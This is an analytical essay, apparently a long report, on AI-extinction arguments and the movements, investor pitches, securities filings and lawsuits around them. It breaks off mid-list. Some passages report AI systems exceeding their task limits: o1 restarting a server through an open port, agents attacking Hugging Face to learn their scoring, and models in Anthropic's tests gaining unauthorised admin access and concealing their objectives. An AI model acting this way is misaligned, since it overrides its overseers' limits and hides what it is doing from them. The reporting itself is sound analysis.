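Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, want the United States and China to ban superintelligence and to stop anyone else from building it. A joint slowdown by the two countries would not satisfy them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they conclude that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they add that they are not exaggerating for effect. The book was an instant *New York Times* bestseller, and both *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* listed it among the best books of 2025.

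### The argument, step by step

The argument starts with how companies make AI. Developers fill a computer with billions of numbers, called weights, and an automatic process repeatedly makes small adjustments to them until the system gives good answers. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares this to growing a plant. Engineers can train a system without being able to predict from its weights how it will behave in new conditions, much as a gardener can supply soil and water without knowing much about DNA.

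Training for a behaviour also doesn't reliably produce a desire for it. Evolution favoured people who sought energy-rich food, but did so by giving them a taste for sugar. Once people could make whatever food they liked, they invented sucralose, which is sweet and has no calories. An AI rewarded for winning people's approval might likewise want something that only accompanied approval in training. With more power, it might drug people to make them look happy, or pursue an aim that has nothing to do with people.

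Such an AI would not need to hate people to harm them. Most people wish orangutans well, yet people destroy their forests for the land. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI to be persistent. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into several servers. One was switched off by mistake, and o1 found an open port and started the server.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people would lose the conflict. AI can copy itself, think faster and work without rest, and it could pay or blackmail people to act for it. They think we can predict the outcome without knowing how it would happen, just as you can be sure the chess program Stockfish will beat you without knowing which moves it will play. They also think humanity gets only one attempt, because after a mistake with an AI strong enough to win, nobody would be left to correct it.

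Each step is plausible, but small doubts add up, as they do with the plot of *AI 2027*. A reader has to be about 99 percent sure of each of five steps to be 95 percent sure of the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares do not accept that their case is a single chain of steps. They write that the future could go many different ways which "all lead to the same place". If they are right, blocking one route to disaster would not help much.

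The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because both players in a chess game start with the same pieces. A beginner with enough extra pieces can beat Stockfish. People would start with all the soldiers, factories and power stations, though we can't tell from the comparison how long that advantage would last.

Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to give a date. They distinguish "easy calls", such as predicting who will win a chess game, from "hard calls", such as predicting the moves. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, they accept that a steady line on a graph often continues for another year or two, but object that nobody knows how high the line must go before AI can kill everyone. Their forecast is more modest than *AI 2027* but harder to check, because it sets no date by which it could be proved wrong, and the only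 direct test of the book's main claim would be to build the AI it warns about.

### Argument and framing in the book

Of the six marks of eschatological framing, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* clearly has a final turning point and a total stake. It has nearness only partly, because it describes a race that is already under way but doesn't say when the race will end. It promises no new world. It also doesn't divide people into good and evil camps, because it argues that nobody gains from building superintelligence, including whoever gets there first.

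One way to separate argument from framing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is to ask whether removing a passage would weaken support for the conclusion. The account of training is argument, since much of the case rests on it. The orangutan example also gives some support, because it shows that indifference can be enough to destroy a species. The title is framing, since it leaves out the condition about current techniques, which a breakthrough in safety could change. Three chapters describe a fictional AI takeover. The story can make that outcome easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that the outcome is likely.

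*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also compares optimistic safety researchers to alchemists proclaiming grand principles about turning lead into gold. The comparison lowers the researchers' standing without examining their methods. Clara Collier says in her review, *More Was Possible*, that it is also unfair to alchemists, whose texts read more like lab notes.

### Collier's objections and the replies

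Some reviewers were simply hostile. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". Collier is a more interesting critic because she worries about superintelligence herself. She also belongs to the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think clearly.

Her main objection is that the book depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden leap from below human ability to far above it, but barely defends that assumption. If AI improves gradually, she argues, people can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance to get it right. Yudkowsky told her, in response to an earlier version of the review, that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff.

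Max Harms, a novelist who also works on alignment, defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He points out that the AIs in the book's story can't improve themselves much until they have disempowered humanity. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that we have one chance to deflect. If we fail, everyone dies, however much we learned from earlier space missions.

Harms is right that practice is different from having extra attempts. But enough practice can make a single attempt likely to succeed, so a lot depends on whether lessons from weaker AI will carry over to stronger AI. Harms says it "seems like a hard call" whether the first dangerous superintelligence will be very similar to current models, which makes it difficult to see how predicting extinction can be an easy call. He could answer that the problem is too hard for us even if the lessons carry over. That may be true,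 but nobody has measured how hard the problem is. His uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it fits poorly with the certainty of the book's title.

Collier also thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses evidence selectively. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would design AI by hand, and concluded that its values would be alien. Companies now grow AI instead, and the book treats this as a reason for the same conclusion. The conclusion may be right either way, but then learning that companies grow AI shouldn't make anyone much more confident of it. Collier adds that today's systems learn from human writing and that their misbehaviour has had familiar motives. Chatbots flatter users, for instance, because flattery keeps people using the product.

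The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. They were as persistent as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, and they ignored the limits of their task. But their goal was to find out how OpenAI was scoring them, which people can easily understand.

### A treaty with a last resort

The book's website offers an unusually specific remedy, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI's governance team published a fuller version in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes that version as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would later join.

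Both drafts would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training GPT-4 took more than ten times as many. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would also have to restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. The website's draft also suggests tracking the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do such research.

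The chip limit supports the training limit fairly well. An H100 performs at most 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of 16 running at full speed would take about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. But the limit for further training of an existing model is only 10²³, which the same cluster could pass in 73 days. The treaty therefore has to rely on informers and inspections as well as on counting chips.

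If sanctions and diplomacy fail, states may sabotage or bomb facilities that are trying to build superintelligence, even in countries that never signed. The authors' certainty matters most here. Suppose a strike on a nuclear-armed country has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. Somebody who is sure the data centre will otherwise kill everyone would accept that risk, but somebody who puts the chance of that at 2 percent probably would not.

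Monitoring chips is one of the easier measures to justify if extinction is unlikely. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, is sceptical that AI is heading towards human extinction, but he says in an endorsement on the book's website that the book's proposals deserve serious consideration.

Collier thinks such limits would "tank the global economy". Harms replies that people could keep using existing AI tools and would lose only the gains from future ones. His reply leaves out the investors who have paid for data centres because they expect better models. A sudden ban could cause a crash even if existing tools stayed available.

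### One diagnosis, three ways to act

The book, PauseAI and StopAI share the diagnosis that companies are racing to build machines that nobody can control. Benford and Snow's scheme, which divides a movement's frame into diagnosis, remedy and reasons for acting, shows where the book and the two groups differ.

| | Yudkowsky and Soares | PauseAI | StopAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame | Mostly the race itself | Companies, and governments that let them continue | Companies that knowingly endanger everyone |
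| Remedy | Treaty against superintelligence | Treaty to pause the most powerful systems until they are safe | Permanent ban |
| Reason to act | Everyone dies otherwise, and there is still time | Public pressure can move politicians | An emergency justifies breaking the law |
| Tactics | Persuading leaders, drafting a treaty | Lawful protest and lobbying | Blockades and hunger strikes |

The diagnosis explains why all three want to stop AI instead of making it safer. The overall risk is the probability that someone builds superintelligence multiplied by the probability that it then kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares put the second probability close to 1 and expect research to lower it very little in time, so the only way they see to reduce the risk is to make it less likely that anyone builds superintelligence. Someone who puts the second probability at 20 percent and thinks research could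 halve it has a good reason to do the research.

But the diagnosis doesn't settle how to lower *b*. That depends on what moves governments, and the groups have made different bets.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023. The group held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later it held protests in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. In June 2025 several dozen members staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety report it had promised. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

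PauseAI has not obtained a pause. Its most visible success came from a narrow complaint that one company had broken a promise over one model. That fits Cress and Snow's finding that homeless people's organisations did better with specific demands, though a single case is weak support.

People who wanted to go further than PauseAI's rules allowed started StopAI, a smaller group, in 2024. Police arrested members who blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office in February 2025, and that September a co-founder of StopAI went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. In November an investigator from the public defender's office, which represented the protesters, served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre. The group hoped a jury would have to consider the threat of extinction.

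The same month, StopAI expelled another founder. The group said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. StopAI warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors. By the end of 2025, the blockades had brought StopAI a lot of press coverage, but no lab had stopped work.

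Yudkowsky's earlier warnings seem to have helped the companies he now wants to stop. The Spectator reports that he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Altman has credited him with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI, though Altman may have been partly taunting him. Transformer's *Book Review* describes the warnings as "not just alarming, but intoxicating", since saying that a machine could rule the world also suggests how powerful its owner might be.

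### The field around the movement

Most people who work on AI safety do not campaign for a ban. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. It traces the community's ideas to the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In their sketch of a typical path, a student joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and keeps up with safety papers on the community's forums.

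Ahmed puts more weight on money in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She doubts that the ideas would have reached the public without hundreds of millions of dollars from sympathetic philanthropies. The community also has its own think tanks and polling organisations, and members post research on forums without peer review because they feel the work is too urgent to wait.

Her team started with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried that dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Starting from one donor's grants is likely to turn up people who share that donor's outlook. Others found more variety. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and met more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. In *The AI Safety Community Exists,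 But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) thinks the community's spread across countries and professions protects it from the charge of insularity.

The charge matters because people who read the same books can make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people in a group of *n* have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging their opinions is only as reliable as averaging those of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

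independent people. With 100 researchers and a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, the answer is about three. Critics who all come from one university department have the same problem.

As a remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require researchers to document their claims and share their materials so that outsiders can challenge them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) criticizes the field more fundamentally, linking it to eugenics and to "utopian-apocalyptic fantasies" and objecting that AI companies design their safety frameworks internally rather than through democratic deliberation. The objection about democracy holds whatever the field's origins, because a company with an impeccable intellectual history could still be the wrong body to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

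### Do high stakes produce cults?

In August 2025, the magazine *Asterisk* published Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, which investigates perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that formed around the rationalist community. Brennan spoke to ten people associated with such groups and to others who knew the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties got people who often distrust outsiders to talk, but may also have made Brennan gentler on the community.

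Most of the article covers three groups. Brennan reports links between six violent deaths and the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, had a domineering leader. Leverage Research set out to develop a grand theory of psychology and ended with factions fighting each other through occult rituals.

None of the three groups centred its doctrine on AI. Brennan attributes the Zizians' violence to an obscure version of decision theory, which held that they should always escalate when threatened. Black Lotus took ideas from a role-playing game, and Leverage's researchers came to believe in something like demons. Fear of AI contributed less directly, by making small decisions feel enormous and leaving people who lacked the skills for AI safety work desperate to attach themselves to anything that might help.

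Isolation and dependence seem at least as important. Leverage's researchers lived and dated within the group, which also supplied their meals, work and therapy, so anyone who left could lose all of this at once. Many members of the troubled groups arrived poor, mentally ill or cut off by their families. Groups did worst when they spent hours analysing one another's minds. Leverage teams that had a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed more normal.

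Most interviewees nevertheless insisted that the beliefs were the core of the problem. Ten interviews can't settle that, but the example of Benton House suggests that believing the stakes are high isn't enough to produce a cult. The residents of this early rationalist group house also thought that the future of humanity depended on them, yet it didn't become a cult. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed, and says the house helped him recover. He now works as a programmer and donates to charities, some of them in AI safety.

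Nobody has compared how often such groups form among people who expect AI to cause extinction with how often they form in, for example, other spiritual or political circles in California. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and nearly all of them seem to have stayed in their jobs.

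StopAI's troubles fit Brennan's account only partly. The group's outward goal should have kept it steady, yet one founder still gave up on nonviolence. But its members went to the police about him, which a closed group would be less likely to do.

### Prophets or disarmers?

Campaigners against superintelligence resemble the antinuclear movement more than they resemble the Millerites, William Miller's followers.

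| | Miller's followers | Antinuclear campaigners | Campaigners against superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the world | Christ's return | Weapons that exist | A machine that nobody has built |
| Date | 1844 | None | None in the book |
| Can people prevent it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What to do | Repent and prepare | Press for treaties | Press for treaties |
| What comes afterwards | Paradise for the saved | The present world, minus the weapons | The present world, minus superintelligence |

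The split between PauseAI and StopAI also has a precedent in the British anti-nuclear movement. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, relied mainly on lawful marches. In 1960 its president, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, resigned and backed the Committee of 100, which organised mass sit-downs where protesters accepted arrest.

The largest difference from opposition to nuclear weapons is the evidence. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what a nuclear weapon did, but people have to infer the dangers of superintelligence from weaker systems and from theory. Opponents of superintelligence are closer in this way to the Millerites, who also reasoned about an event nobody had seen. But the Millerites reasoned from scripture, whereas arguments about how training works can be tested with experiments.

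The nuclear precedent also offers limited reassurance. The treaty's drafters note that 191 countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb anyway. The world has survived those four failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would not survive a single failure of an AI treaty, so theirs would have to work much better than the nuclear treaty it imitates.

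### Despair and action

People who are certain of doom may see no point in campaigning against it. Yudkowsky came close to such certainty on 1 April 2022, when he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because, he said, humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post ostensibly an April Fool's joke. MIRI did not give up, and three years later its leaders published a book asking readers to act.

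The book avoids fatalism because its authors, though sure that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence, think people can still prevent it from being built. AI Frontiers reports that they chose the "if" in the title deliberately. They also advise readers on how to live with the threat. BJGP Life's article, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that they end with C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if nuclear war was going to kill everyone, it should find people "doing sensible and human things".

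There is little evidence about how readers respond. Good sales show interest, and people who join protests have selected themselves, so we can't infer from either how many others read the argument and gave up. Brennan's interviews include both people who were discouraged and people who were motivated. Some found it hard to care about any ordinary career if humanity was about to end, and drifted between small grants and badly run non-profits. Blume, at Benton House, got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. This worked for a while, but he says, "You burn out on it eventually."

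## Investor pitches, securities filings and lawsuits

While Yudkowsky and Soares were asking readers to help stop superintelligence, others who expected it were asking investors to fund it.

### Five pitches

OpenAI gave investors in its for-profit arm the usual warning that they could lose their money. More unusually, it advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". That remark implies that even a successful investment might be pointless, but it is also close to the largest claim a company can make for a product. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. In October 2025 it replaced the capped profits with ordinary shares.

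Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors focused on beating competitors. According to TechCrunch, which obtained the documents, the company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The pitch put a date on a final turning point, though a commercial one, which gave investors a reason to invest immediately.

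Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told its shareholders in June 2024 that AI 10,000 times smarter than people would arrive within ten years. He also said he thought he had been born to bring it about. Son was explaining how he would spend the shareholders' money and did not ask them for more.

Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, had about ten employees and no product when it raised its first $1 billion. Aschenbrenner's fund buys shares in companies that should profit as AI grows, such as chipmakers and electricity suppliers, so it can make money even if his predicted date for AGI is wrong.

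| Who | Promise | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI, after which money may not matter | None | About $13 billion from Microsoft by 2023 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A lead that nobody can close | 2025 or 2026 | $450 million that May, then up to $6 billion from Amazon and Google |
| Son, 2024 | AI 10,000 times smarter than people | Within ten years | None raised; SoftBank led a $40 billion round in OpenAI in 2025 |
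| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence as the first product | None | $3 billion by April 2025 |
| Aschenbrenner | Profits from the approach of AGI | 2027 | More than $1.5 billion by 2025 |

None of the five relied on the threat of extinction. Safe Superintelligence came closest, since its name implies that there is an unsafe kind.

Anthropic's deadline has almost passed, and its prediction looks doubtful. The company is among the leaders, but China's best models are only a few months behind. Anthropic no longer seems to think the race is over. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's new prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. On this reading, the decisive period of the race has moved from 2025 to whenever recursive self-improvement is achieved.

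### The deep-hype account

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain how promises like these keep attracting money. Ordinary hype is short-lived because people soon find out whether the product works. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some vague later time, so it is almost impossible to check now.

On this account, uncertainty sustains the promise of AGI. Nobody knows exactly what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come, what it will be worth, or how it will affect government, the economy, relations between states, ethics or human survival. Promoters fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that pass for technical knowledge because engineers and scientists present them. These fictions attract money, much as the sociology of expectations holds that other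 promises do, and new uncertainties then allow more fictions. A vague technology also survives disappointment better than a narrow one, because a company that fails to deliver AGI can redefine it, which a company that promised a better insulin can't do.

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital suits this kind of promise because it is speculative in several ways. Investors imagine future markets, accept years of losses and bet on machines that don't yet exist. They also make an ethical bet when they fund projects that claim to protect humanity, which lets them present a large gamble as a duty.

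An investor can back a company with only a weak belief that it will succeed. Safe Superintelligence's first round reportedly valued it at $5 billion. If the company will end up worth either $1 trillion or nothing, an investor at that price breaks even with a 0.5 percent chance of success, ignoring delay and later share issues. By April 2025 the valuation was $32 billion, which raises the break-even chance to 3.2 percent. The company had still released nothing, and outsiders had no good way to tell which percentage was closer to its actual chance of success.

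The account fits Anthropic much less well. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Customers were paying for software that already worked. Two of the five pitches also had dates close enough to check, which deep hype is supposed to avoid. Belsunces Gonçalves analyses what AGI's promoters said, so the paper can't establish what persuaded the people who paid.

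### What Anthropic told the SEC

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission in it, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. A claim in an S-1 therefore carries far more legal risk than the same claim in an essay on a personal website.

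The rule gives lawyers a reason to list everything that could go wrong, because investors can't easily sue over a risk they were warned about. So a general warning in an S-1 is weak evidence that the company's leaders believe it. Specific admissions are better evidence, because they embarrass the company and rivals can quote them.

Extinction is hard to fit into the risk section of a securities filing, which describes how investors could lose money. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) illustrated this with mock risk factors. The State of AI, a website, predicted a "translation" of the danger into the usual terms of securities law. It also noted that Anthropic could not easily play the danger down, since Hubinger, its head of alignment science, had publicly put the risk of extinction above 10 percent.

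In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that this concern exists "within our organization", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But the company also translates many of its warnings into business risks. If models improve faster than the safeguards, it expects a higher chance of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", a passage Ortutay (2026) quotes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to pay after a catastrophe.

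*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One gained administrator access with a password it had found, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks. It also disclosed that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". On 2 November it added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration.

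Critics disagreed about whether the filing was too dramatic or too tame. The blogger Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, called it a new "Book of Revelations" and counted 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful". On the six marks, the filing is much less apocalyptic than Amodei's January essay. It does have a total stake, and the founders' letter presents the company as a chosen agent, set up largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. But the filing uses "imminently" to describe faster research, not an approaching end.

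By contrast, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misalignment mostly as a routine problem, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He is right that the grammar matters, because a sentence in which "advanced AI" poses the risk leaves out who is building it. Anthropic is franker in the passages about misbehaving models, because it writes "our models" and "our code".

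Amodei is more definite when he speaks for himself than the filing is. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. None of the warnings that Nolan, Mills and Ortutay quote from the filing includes a probability. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

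Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and thinks AI needs a second kind of prospectus. That is mainly a criticism of securities law, which protects only people who buy shares. The length of the warnings also may not reflect how much a company's technology threatens humanity. Meta used 15,600 words on risk when it went public, but Mills's figures include 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that is not widely seen as such a threat.

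### Companies that mention no risk at all

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline from other large companies. It examined 539 public documents from 200 companies: the 100 largest listed companies in the world and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model coded passages for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none. The estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 54 to 70. Together, these figures imply that about 65 of the 100 randomly drawn companies acknowledged none.

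Companies that develop general-purpose AI are a fairer comparison for Anthropic than a supermarket is, because they have more to disclose about AI. Among those in the sample, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only 15 percent acknowledged the risk of misalignment. Almost no company of any kind mentioned competition that undermines safety or the concentration of power among those who control AI, although experts ranked both among the most severe risks. Anthropic, which was not in the sample because it had not yet listed its shares, mentions both in its S-1.

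Disclosure can change how companies behave. Saeri and colleagues cite evidence that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent, relative to European peers, once they had to report them. But emissions are easy to count, and there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to escaping control.

### Is doom marketing?

In October 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. He says companies exploited a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and a public with few ways to question technologists, and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant. Ball doesn't accuse them all of lying, and thinks they "now seem to believe this myth themselves".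 Other critics are blunter and have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which means hyping its products as so good that they are bad, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

If the blunt version is right, people in the industry should warn more when they have more to sell. OpenAI's history seems to show the reverse. Altman's starkest warning came in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and his 2024 essay, written when he had a very popular product, hardly mentions the danger. The industry did not invent the story, either. Ball himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI.

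Some people warn more about AI after leaving the industry, when they should have less to gain from doing so. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, and *The New York Times* reported that he was prepared to forfeit about $1.7 million in shares as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused. Coxon quit Anthropic weeks before it went public.

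These cases are good evidence that the individuals were sincere, though they count for little against Ball, who allows for sincerity. But if sincere and insincere warnings both count as the industry's myth, no resignation could be evidence against him. That leaves a claim about who benefits from the warnings, which is easier to defend.

Talk of doom may not help sell shares. Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh humanity's long-term benefit against their profits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company called the returns on its safety spending unclear. A company that thought doom sold shares would presumably have given it more room than Mowshowitz found.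 If the technique worked in general, more than 15 percent of listed AI developers would probably mention misalignment.

The warnings did not deter buyers either. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, estimated a price of $70 to $78 per share. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the company set the price at $83 the next day, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June.

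The price is weak evidence of whether investors believed the warnings. If AI kills everyone, a share in Anthropic and a government bond are equally worthless, so an investor choosing between them can ignore extinction. Only disasters that leave markets open, such as a ban, a ruinous lawsuit or the loss of a large customer, should lower the price. Anthropic had already lost government business, though not for warning about extinction. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

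The argument that this language is marketing is stronger for other audiences. OpenAI used its higher purpose to recruit, and officials frightened by a company's warnings may end up taking its advice. Ball is also right that journalists treat people who build AI as authorities on its effects on the world, although building a system and forecasting its effects are different skills. He describes a BBC presenter answering only "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton told her that an extinction risk above 10 percent was "not unreasonable".

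Ball concludes that the real counter-argument is about framing, not numbers or probabilities. That is too lenient on the industry. The presenter could have asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10 percent and what evidence would lower it to 1 percent. If he had no good answer, viewers would have had reason to doubt the figure regardless of who gains from it.

### Two lawsuits

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not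 need to wait for one.

Under US antitrust law, customers can sue rivals that agree to produce less and so raise prices, but they need evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough by itself, because each may have its own reasons. Several executives who say publicly that AI is moving too fast may have reached that view independently. Amodei's request for a waiver could help either side in a lawsuit, because it suggests both that he thought some safety talks might be illegal and that he was asking permission before holding them.

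The companies' most natural defence is that they kept competing. Critics cite the same fact when they accuse company leaders of warning about a race while taking part in it.

The second suit asks for nearly the opposite, a court order blocking further development of the most advanced models. The consumer-rights group Public Citizen and other non-profits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

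Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own words as evidence, so the warnings could hurt the companies here by helping to show that their leaders knew of a danger. They are less useful for showing that developing a particular model is an unfair practice, since a judge would need to know how large the danger is and what the defendants failed to do about it. The companies' lawyers can also point to the hedges. Neither suit has produced a ruling on these questions, and the second did not stop Anthropic from selling its shares above the expected range six days later.

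Together the suits make it legally riskier for executives to speak candidly about AI. An executive who supports a slowdown may face the subscribers' argument, and one who warns of extinction but keeps developing AI may face Public Citizen's. Saying nothing would avoid both, but a listed company has less freedom to do that because shareholders can sue it for omitting a serious risk it knew about. OpenAI, which is also planning to sell shares, will have to decide how much of what Altman wrote in 2015 to include in its own prospectus.

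## Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and the charge of a doomsday cult

Opponents of AI regulation use end-times language too. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, argues that people who warn about AI are helping to prepare the way for the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition comes to power before the end of the world. The investor Marc Andreessen promises that AI will save the world and says that slowing it down causes deaths.

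### Thiel's lectures

Thiel gave four talks of about two hours each in San Francisco between 15 September and 6 October 2025. The organisers told the audience to keep them off the record, but recordings leaked. The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) reported that he called the climate activist Greta Thunberg and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

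In the opening talk, Thiel said that an Antichrist of the 17th or 18th century would have been an evil scientist. He said today's is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer". "Eliezer" is Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* points out that Thiel once funded him. In the second talk, Thiel also named Nick Bostrom.

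Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives enough detail to reconstruct Thiel's argument. He takes from the Gospel of Matthew that the Antichrist will win power by "talking about Armageddon non-stop", and from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians that the Antichrist will promise "peace and safety". Without the scripture, the argument has four premises.

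1. People who are frightened enough of a catastrophe will accept a world authority that promises to prevent it.
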